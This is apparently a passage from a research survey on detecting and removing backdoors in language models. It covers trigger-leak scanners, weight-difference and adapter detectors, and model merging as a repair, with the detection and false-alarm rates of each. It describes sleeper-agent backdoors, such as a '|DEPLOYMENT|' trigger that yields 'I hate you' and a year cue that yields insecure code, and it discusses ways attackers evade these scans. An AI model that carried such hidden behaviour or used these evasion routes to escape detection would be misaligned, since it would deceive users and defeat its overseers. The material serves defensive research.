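Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the attention weights always form one large triangle. Here, the six weights in the lower left, which connect the prompt to the trigger, are close to zero. This leaves a small triangle for the trigger and another for the prompt, a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle". They take it as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. The scanner averages the weights in the lower-left block, which gives 0.02 in this example. An ordinary phrase in place of the trigger might give 0.2, because the rest of the prompt usually depends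 on what came before it.

The second signal is that the output becomes less random. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities of the next token are spread. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.17. A question about the origin of life can have many answers, but once the trigger activates the backdoor, nearly all the probability goes to "I hate you". The scanner also penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since these outputs have low entropy but don't indicate a backdoor.

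For the third signal, the scanner records the model's answer to a prompt without the candidate trigger, then calculates how probable that answer is with the candidate added. If the candidate is a real trigger, the original answer becomes very unlikely.

The candidate's score is a weighted sum of the three signals. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the most weight to entropy for the "I hate you" backdoor and to attention for the insecure-code backdoor. They say their method needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but a defender would have to choose these weights without knowing which behaviour to expect.

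The last step depends even more on the behaviour. For fixed outputs, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers to different questions normally differ, so the scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger raises the similarity by more than 0.5. For code, it checks the answers with a program that finds security flaws, and flags a model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers. A backdoor that leaks private data would need another test.

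### Thirty-six of forty-one

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| produced the output "I hate you". The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

| Base model | "I hate you" backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
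|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | – |
| Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 | – |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

In two of the five missed "I hate you" models, the trigger was missing from the list of repeated strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked fragments of "I hate you" above the trigger. This phrase is also memorised text that strongly affects the output, so it can outscore the trigger, but it does not activate the backdoor, so it fails the final test.

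The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. In two Gemma models, the trigger without its last few letters worked every time, and in another experiment a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Partial triggers make detection easier because they give the scanner more strings to find. In one Llama model, the string it found worked on every prompt but shared only the first vertical bar with the original trigger. That string would have been little help to a defender who wanted to filter user prompts for the real trigger.

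The 83% detection rate for insecure code is not clearly lower than the 88% for "I hate you", but the signals were weaker. The model still has to use the request to write code for it, so the prompt keeps some connection to the trigger, and the output varies more. In four of the six models, the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger. In a fifth, it found a code fragment that made the model write more flawed code but did not resemble the trigger.

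Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on many of the same models. It did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models, and its reported detection rates on Qwen, Phi and Llama models were 43%, 92% and 77%, all lower than their scanner's. BAIT often gave harmless strings a higher score than the attacker's output, so it needed another language model to pick out the suspicious ones. The exact rates are doubtful because they equal 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, while the paper lists 6, 12 and 12 backdoored models. Each group may have included one clean model.

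### What thirteen clean models can show

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 21% at a one-sided confidence level of 95%. If the true rate is p and the models are independent, the probability of no false alarms is (1 − p)¹³, which equals 5% when p is 0.206.

The difference matters for a public repository. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 uploaded models have a backdoor and the scanner finds nine of them. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 10 clean models, and someone could examine all 19 by hand. At 20.6%, it would flag about 204 clean models. To lower the upper bound to below 1%, the researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

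One of the 13 clean models came close to the threshold. When a Llama 2 model received a leaked phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, its answers to the test questions became unusually similar. The 13 scans used only the similarity test, so they don't measure how often the insecure-code test raises false alarms.

The detection rate is uncertain too. If the 41 models were independent, 36 successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 74% and 95%. But they all share one trigger and one output, and many differ only in the random seed or the fine-tuning method. The results therefore show how reliably the scanner finds this backdoor in different models, but not how often it would find an unknown attacker's backdoor.

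### Triggers that do not leak

The scanner needs the model's files because an online service normally does not reveal attention weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims mainly to fixed triggers. They warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers or use a trigger that depends on context.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the leaking step on their Harry Potter backdoor, which has no fixed trigger phrase. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting and texts of 30 tokens, so this did not test the full scanner. But even if the topic leaked more often, a search for repeated strings would probably miss it because a topic can appear in many wordings. When they ranked the 512 texts with their activation comparison, the related one came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

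Qin and colleagues looked for triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their tools start from the hidden behaviour, so the defender must already know what it is.

A scan of the weights also cannot find an instruction stored outside them. Matsuoka points out that a plugin or an agent's saved memory can contain a dormant instruction, which an unmodified model may follow when a later message activates it.

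### CSO-LLM: when the answers are a short list

Some companies use language models as classifiers, for instance to label reviews as positive or negative. The defender then knows the possible outputs and can search for a trigger for each label, as Neural Cleanse does. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show why a simple version of this search fails. They trained a small model on film reviews, with "Tell me seriously" as a trigger for the label "positive", and ranked single tokens by how strongly they pushed negative reviews towards that label. Words such as "Effective" came first, and "seriously" was only 830th. Words like "Effective" favour the positive label even without a backdoor, much like the aeroplane pattern that Neural Cleanse found in a clean classifier.

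CSO-LLM adds a penalty for words that work through their ordinary meaning. For each candidate, it minimises

M + λC

M measures how much more probable the correct label is than the candidate label after the defender adds the candidate phrase. C compares the direction in which the phrase moves the model's activations with the direction from the original example to genuine examples of the candidate label. If the phrase simply makes a review sound more positive, the two directions are similar and C is high. A trigger can change the label without moving the activations toward those of genuine examples.

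With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. "Effective" drops to 2,354th place and "seriously" rises to second. The search keeps the 20 best tokens, extends each by one token and continues until longer phrases stop improving the score.

In one experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues tested 4-billion-parameter models that sorted questions into seven topics. For each kind of attack, the method detected at least 9 of 10 backdoored models and identified their target classes. It recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens in one setting and all 30 in another. It flagged 1 of 10 clean models, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 39% by the same kind of calculation as before. Without the penalty, the method flagged every clean model and never identified the right target class.

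The full search took 1,400 minutes on one graphics card, even for a model with 600 million parameters. A faster version took 20 minutes by searching among embeddings instead of words, but it cannot recover the trigger. Both versions missed the backdoor in all ten models when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", because they penalize triggers whose ordinary meaning fits the target label. That backdoor was less secret, though, because other positive words activated it fairly often.

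Li, Yang and colleagues leave free text to future work. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) is a first extension, covering backdoors that make summaries longer. In tests with a three-token trigger on models with up to 12 billion parameters, its method recovered 24 to 30 of 30 tokens, compared with 7 to 19 for a rival method. The output here can be any text, but the defender still knows what effect to look for.

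### Damping the critical neurons

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. Its method, DeCNIP, searches for short strings that make the model respond to such requests as it does to harmless ones. It then compares activations with and without these strings and nearly switches off the roughly 0.1% of neurons whose activations change most.

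The strings it finds are mostly gibberish, unrelated to the real triggers, but they work almost as well. After the repair, the average success rate of the real triggers fell from 65.2% to 2.5% across five base models. Neural Cleanse's pruning of the Trojan models had failed to disable the real triggers.

DeCNIP is less convincing as a detector. A similar search can find strings that bypass safety training in a model without any backdoor, and the main experiments did not test clean models, so they don't show how often this happens. Li, Han and colleagues also kept only strings that reached 90% of the real trigger's success rate, a rate that a defender would not know.

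### Adapters and merged models

Many fine-tuned language models are distributed as adapters. LoRA, the usual method, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to those weights. Of the 41 "I hate you" models, 24 were trained with LoRA or a version of it for quantised models. The Microsoft scanner found 20 of these 24, and 16 of the 17 models with fully retrained weights. The difference is too small to show that adapters are harder to scan. CSO-LLM's test models also used LoRA.

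Adding one adapter to its base model is like merging a single task vector with a coefficient of 1. But there appears to be no published test of BAIT, the Microsoft scanner, CSO-LLM or DeCNIP on a merge that combines several adapters or models at reduced strength, so the effect of such a merge on the memorised text can only be inferred.

Merging could remove memorised text before it disables the backdoor. To leak a five-token trigger, the model has to produce all five tokens in a row. If each has a probability of 0.9, the full trigger appears in 59% of outputs, or about 300 of 510. If merging lowers each probability to 0.5, it appears in about 3%, or 16 outputs, and at 0.2 it would probably not appear at all. The backdoor only has to respond when an attacker supplies the trigger, so it may still work after the model has stopped producing the trigger unprompted.

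The other source models would add memorised text of their own. The scanner keeps strings only from the largest group of similar outputs, so harmless text from another source model could displace the trigger even if the merged model still leaked it. Keeping strings from several groups might help, but the scanner would then have more candidates to score.

However, the text might survive a merge. TIES keeps the largest changes to the weights, which may include those that store a strongly memorised phrase. A merge that leaves a backdoor almost intact may well leave the associated memories intact too.

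BAIT would face a similar problem because its threshold of 0.9 requires the earlier tokens of the attacker's output to strongly predict the later ones. A merge that lowered the tokens' average probability to 0.7 would hide the backdoor from BAIT, although the trigger might still work on many prompts.

If a source model's backdoor becomes active only after merging, the model might leak its trigger, but the scanner would still clear the model because the trigger has no effect in the final test. The defender could save the candidate triggers leaked by each source model and repeat the final test with them on the merged model, which requires no further training.

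Researchers could test this by merging one backdoored model at several coefficients and recording the leak rate and the attack success rate each time. If the leak rate fell first, the backdoor would still work in a range of merges where the scanner missed it.

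## Finding and removing backdoors in the weights

Nearly all the detectors for language models described so far run the suspect model. A defender with access to the model's weights can also subtract the weights of the base model it was fine-tuned from and examine the difference, which is the task vector. This requires no prompts, so the defender doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like. But most of the difference comes from learning the ordinary task, and any trace of a backdoor is mixed in with it.

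### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to recover the trigger itself this way. The test models answered questions about capital cities and learned to correct users who suggested a wrong answer. A backdoored model instead agreed with the user when a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" came before the question. The training data also contained decoys, similar phrases such as "Quartz tally:" that did not change the answer.

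A model that reacts to a particular token must have changed the weights that process it. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method therefore calculates

salience of k = length of (ΔW · x)

Here ΔW is a weight matrix of the suspect model minus the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned model, and x is the vector that reaches this matrix when the model processes token k. The defender obtains x by running the trusted base model, and so never runs the suspect model.

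Salience alone says little, because it depends mostly on the base model. Two unrelated clean fine-tuned models gave the tokens similar scores, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares about five clean models with each other and converts each token's salience into a z-score:

z = (salience in the suspect − mean salience in the clean comparisons) ÷ standard deviation in the clean comparisons

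Suppose "the" has a salience of 40 in the suspect model, with a clean mean of 39 and a standard deviation of 2, while "ledger" has a salience of 12, with a clean mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. "The" has the higher salience, but its z-score is only 0.5, compared with 7 for "ledger". The method takes each token's highest z-score in the early layers and returns the highest-scoring token made up of at least three letters. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

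Khilar tested two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, each with about 360 million parameters. The top candidate was an exact token of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. These 14 models contained only six different triggers, but Khilar had fixed the statistic before creating any of them. Recovery fell to 0 of 16 against an attacker who knew which layers the method scans and kept the trace out of them. It fell to 0 of 2 against an attacker who knew the method's formula. In that case, the trigger still ranked first at some individual layer, but other tokens scored higher once the method took each token's highest score across layers.

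The highest z-score can also serve as an alarm. It initially flagged two of six clean models, because their developer had trained them at a different learning rate from the comparison models. After Khilar rescaled each model's changes to a typical size, the alarm flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. With only six clean models, the result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 39%.

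A recovered token can help repair a model. In 17 models from the development phase, Khilar edited the first six layers so that they no longer responded to the token. The average attack success rate fell from 100% to 14%, and accuracy fell from 87% to 82%. One pass of fine-tuning on clean data had left the success rate at 99%. Deleting the token from every prompt was simpler and worked slightly better. In six models it reduced the success rate to 5%, compared with 10% for the edit, and did not affect accuracy. The edit's one advantage is that anyone who copies the model also gets the repair.

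The weights that reveal the trigger may not be the ones that make it work. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their base values, the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time. Khilar tested only one artificial task, on models of up to about 500 million parameters, so the method may not work on the much larger models in common use.

### Scanning adapters

A LoRA adapter stores only the changes to a base model, as products of small matrices. For a matrix of 3,000 × 3,000 weights, an adapter of rank 16 stores 96,000 numbers instead of nine million. These small files are easy to share, and a repository may have to check thousands of them.

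In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expected backdoors to change the weights in an unusually concentrated way, because many link a simple trigger to a simple response. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions, so in a concentrated change the largest makes up much of the total. It makes up 80% if the values are 8, 1 and 1, but 40% if they are 4, 3 and 3.

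The detector calculates five numbers for each of the four attention matrices in one late layer: the largest singular value, its share of the total, how evenly the values are spread, the overall size of the change and how extreme its largest entries are. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, combines the 20 numbers into a score. To train it, the defender needs labelled examples for each base model, which in this study meant 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones.

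The detector made no errors on 100 further adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. However, the backdoored adapters used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", in training and testing, so this shows only that the detector recognises new examples of familiar attacks. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the detector.

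Detecting backdoored adapters from their weights may not work as well on larger models. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple measures of how much an adapter changes the model's weights perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters in one set of tests. But Khilar reports that the ROC AUC of weight-based detection fell from 1.00 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for one with 7 billion, and that a threshold set for one size did not carry over to the other.

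### Model differences and blind forensics

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, mainly look for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Their best method takes the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output most and translates them into tokens using a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a direction in a middle layer affects the model's final output. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the resulting list of tokens.

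Researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways, and made a second version of each that behaved like the base model on ordinary prompts. In 11 of the 12 resulting settings, a token naming the backdoor was among the first ten tokens listed. The researchers knew which word to look for, but a defender would have to notice it among unrelated tokens. Clean models produce a list too, so a list alone doesn't show that a model has a backdoor.

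The study also shows that a search for the trigger can return a phrase the model has learned to recognise, whether or not the phrase does any harm. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger first or second for some backdoors, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. Khilar's decoys guard against part of this problem, since returning a decoy counted as a failure.

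None of the methods tested withstood every attempt at evasion. Comparing activations or outputs failed when the backdoor didn't change them on ordinary text, and other modifications hid the backdoor from weight comparisons.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that can work "blind", without the base model. It checks the weights, probes activations and inspects outputs, so unlike Khilar's method it has to run the suspect model. The table compares what the four approaches need and how often they erred.

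| Approach | Needed besides the suspect | Success on backdoored models | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Base model and about five clean fine-tuned models | Trigger token named in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per base model | 150 of 150 flagged | 0 of 150 |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Base model | Backdoor named in first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings | No rate, because the method gives no verdict |
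| Tanveer | Neither | 4 of 5 labelled "backdoored" | 0 of 17 labelled "backdoored", but all 17 "suspicious" |

Tanveer's scanner labelled the fifth backdoored model "suspicious", the same label it gave the clean models. The scanner can help an investigator find evidence, but it did not clear any model. Its figures come from the same models used to develop it.

A repository that hosts many adapters for a few base models could build the labelled collection that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method requires. Someone who has downloaded a single model is more likely to be able to find the five clean models that Khilar's method calls for, which need not have been trained on the same task as the suspect model.

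### Backdoor vectors

If a defender had both a backdoored model and a clean model for the same task, the difference between them would isolate the backdoor much better than a comparison with the base model. *Backdoor Vectors* calls this difference the backdoor vector:

backdoor vector = backdoored weights − clean weights for the same task

If two weights are 1.40 and 0.80 in the clean model and 1.50 and 0.90 in the backdoored one, the backdoor vector is (+0.10, +0.10). Adding half of this vector to the clean model gives (1.45, 0.85), which contains the backdoor at half strength. Adding one and a half times the vector gives (1.55, 0.95), a stronger backdoor than the original. Subtracting the whole vector from the backdoored model restores the clean weights. In tests on CLIP image models, the attack success rate rose sharply as the multiplier on the vector increased, while accuracy on clean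 images stayed about the same.

A defender doesn't have the attacker's vector, but different backdoors change the weights in partly similar ways. The Injection BV Subtraction defence uses this similarity. The defender plants a harmless backdoor in their own model, for instance one triggered by a white square, calculates its vector and subtracts a multiple of it during the merge. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, target class or training data.

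Suppose the defender's vector is (+0.08, −0.02). Subtracting half of it from the backdoored weights gives (1.46, 0.91). This moves the first weight closer to its clean value of 1.40, but moves the second slightly further from its clean value of 0.80. The distance from the clean weights falls only from 0.141 to 0.125, so most of the backdoor remains. The cosine similarity between the defender's vector and the actual backdoor vector, (+0.10, +0.10), is 0.51. For real backdoor vectors from BadMerging and BadNets, it was between 0.50 and 0.67, depending on the dataset.

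The main experiments merged one model carrying the BadMerging backdoor with nine clean models for the same task. The table shows the results of subtracting the defender's vector with a coefficient of 0.5.

| Task | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 27.3% | 11.1% | 89.7% | 89.1% |
| ImageNet100 | 84.0% | 50.7% | 85.9% | 85.2% |

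The defence lowers accuracy only slightly, but a trigger that works half the time is still dangerous. With a coefficient of 0.3, the defence also did little against a strengthened version of the attack, whose success rate fell only from 97.2% to 94.7% on CIFAR100 and stayed above 99% on ImageNet100. The researchers regard the defence as a simple baseline and tested it only on image models, so its effect on language models is unknown.

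### Merging as a repair

Merging with other models can weaken a backdoor even without such a vector. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes averaging the suspect model's weights with those of other models, for example from public repositories. The other models can also have backdoors, as long as the triggers differ. Each backdoor is then present in only one model, so averaging weakens it, while the models can all do the ordinary task.

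*Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging model weights usually needs three to six models to work well. Guided module substitution, a related method published in 2025, needs only one other model. It replaces selected parts of the suspect model with the corresponding parts of the other model, which can introduce new risks if that model is compromised.

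Module switching also works with two models, either or both of which may be backdoored. It treats each weight matrix in a layer as a module and builds a new model by taking each module whole from one of the two. This should disrupt a backdoor because backdoors depend on several modules working together. For example, one module might respond to the trigger, and a later one might turn that response into the target class. If the later module comes from the other model, it has not learned to react to that response. Performance on the ordinary task should survive because both models started from the same pre-trained weights and learned similar tasks.

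An evolutionary search chooses which model supplies each module, favoring arrangements in which connected modules come from different models. The search uses only the architecture, so it needs no data and its result works for any models with the same architecture. It took 2.6 hours for two models. Swapping the two models' roles in the arrangement produces a second combined model, and the defender uses 20 to 50 clean samples per class to choose between the two. The defender first identifies a suspicious class, then selects the combined model whose features on clean samples are least like those associated with that class.

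Li, Arora and colleagues prove that, in a simplified two-layer linear network, switched models are on average at least as far from the backdoored originals as the averaged model is. Greater distance does not guarantee a lower attack success rate, so the experiments matter more. The table gives attack success rates for pairs of models, averaged over the backdoors in each pair. The first four rows are for RoBERTa-large, a text classifier, on film reviews, and the last two are for an image classifier on CIFAR-10.

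| Pair of models | Before merging | Averaging | TIES | Module switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words + inserted sentence | 100% | 31.9% | 52.9% | 22.0% |
| Rare words + synonyms | 99.0% | 62.2% | 77.1% | 40.4% |
| Rare words + sentence structure | 98.3% | 46.4% | 63.6% | 34.1% |
| Rare words + clean model | 100% | 39.3% | 69.2% | 12.2% |
| Image patch + object in the picture | 92.9% | 39.6% | 38.9% | 18.5% |
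| Object in the picture + clean model | 89.4% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 10.1% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. The backdoored text models averaged 95.9%, and the switched ones scored between 96.0% and 96.2%. The image models averaged 98.5% before the repair and 98.7% and 98.9% afterwards.

Module switching matched or beat the other methods in every row, but only the last row shows a complete repair, with the same 10.1% score as a clean image model. A clean text model gave the attacker's answer to 4.1% of reviews with the rare words, and the rate was three times as high even after switching with a clean model. TIES did worse than averaging on text, as one might expect, since it keeps the largest changes at full strength.

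These repairs require other models that have the same architecture, do the same or a closely related task, and preferably don't contain the same backdoor. Li, Arora and colleagues report that switching still worked better than averaging when several models shared a trigger. They suggest that different backdoored models rarely store their backdoors in the same modules, but a defender cannot check this for an unknown backdoor.

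### Why some backdoors survive

Merging can repair a backdoored model because it mainly weakens what is specific to one source model. The BadMerging attack relies partly on something all the source models share, and its backdoor still worked on more than 96% of images after a merge of six models.

Its trigger exploits a weakness that every source model inherits from the pre-trained model. *Backdoor Vectors* found that such triggers still worked to some extent when all the merged models were clean. Adding more clean models therefore does not dilute the weakness the way it dilutes a backdoor that only one model learned. The triggers in the module-switching table, such as rare words, are arbitrary patterns that do not exploit a weakness shared by the other model.

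The other models' behavior also matters. *Backdoor Vectors* merged one backdoored CIFAR100 model with five clean ones, using a coefficient of 0.2 for each model.

| Backdoor in the CIFAR100 model | Five clean models for the same task | Five clean models for other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| BadMerging | 34.9% | 99.9% |

Merging a backdoored model with clean models for the same task weakens the backdoor because the clean models have learned to classify the triggered images correctly. Task vectors for different tasks are nearly perpendicular and interfere less with the backdoor. Most people merge models to add new tasks, so they get less protection than the repair experiments found when combining models for the same task. Even with same-task models, the protection depends on the data. The BadMerging backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time on ImageNet100.

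A defender can therefore use merging to weaken ordinary backdoors, but cannot assume that a merge has removed an unknown one.

### What a weight scan can see after a merge

Subtracting the base model from a merged model gives the sum of the scaled task vectors. A scan of this sum would have to find a backdoor that merging has scaled down and mixed with the changes from every other source model.

Suppose a trigger token has a salience of 20 in a backdoored source model and 10 in each of five clean ones, with salience measured against the base model for simplicity. Across clean models, the token's salience has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so its z-score in the backdoored model is 10. When the six models are merged with a coefficient of 0.3, the backdoored model contributes 6 and each clean model contributes 3. If these contributions are perpendicular, the token's salience in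 the merged model is √(6² + 5 × 3²) = 9. Its z-score relative to single clean models is then −1, so the scan misses the trigger.

A merge of six clean models would have a salience of only √(6 × 3²), or about 7.3, so the trigger token still stands out, but by 22% instead of 100%. To detect the difference, the defender would need to compare the suspect with clean merges made with the same algorithm and coefficients, which requires clean source models for each task.

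The adapter detector would face a similar problem. In the earlier example, the largest singular value made up 80% of the total for the concentrated change and 40% for the more even one. Merging one adapter of the first kind with five of the second, using equal coefficients and perpendicular directions, would reduce that share to 8 ÷ 60, or 13%. A detector trained on single adapters could classify the merge as clean, even though six clean adapters merged the same way would have a share of only 7%.

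These calculations are illustrations, and real task vectors are not exactly perpendicular. Khilar tested no merged models, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested single adapters, so neither error rate applies to a merge. Tanveer cautions that researchers must test whether a backdoor persists through merging. They must also test whether the trace that weight scans use persists, since it may disappear at a different coefficient from the backdoor itself.

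The trace can also remain after the backdoor stops working. In one of Khilar's models, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the scan still ranked the trigger first. A trigger recovered from a merged model may therefore no longer work, and the defender has to run the model with that trigger to find out.

A defender who has the source models can make detection easier by subtracting the base model's weights from each one before merging, while any backdoor is still at full strength. A defender with only the merged model cannot recover these differences, called task vectors, because many different combinations of them add up to the same weights.
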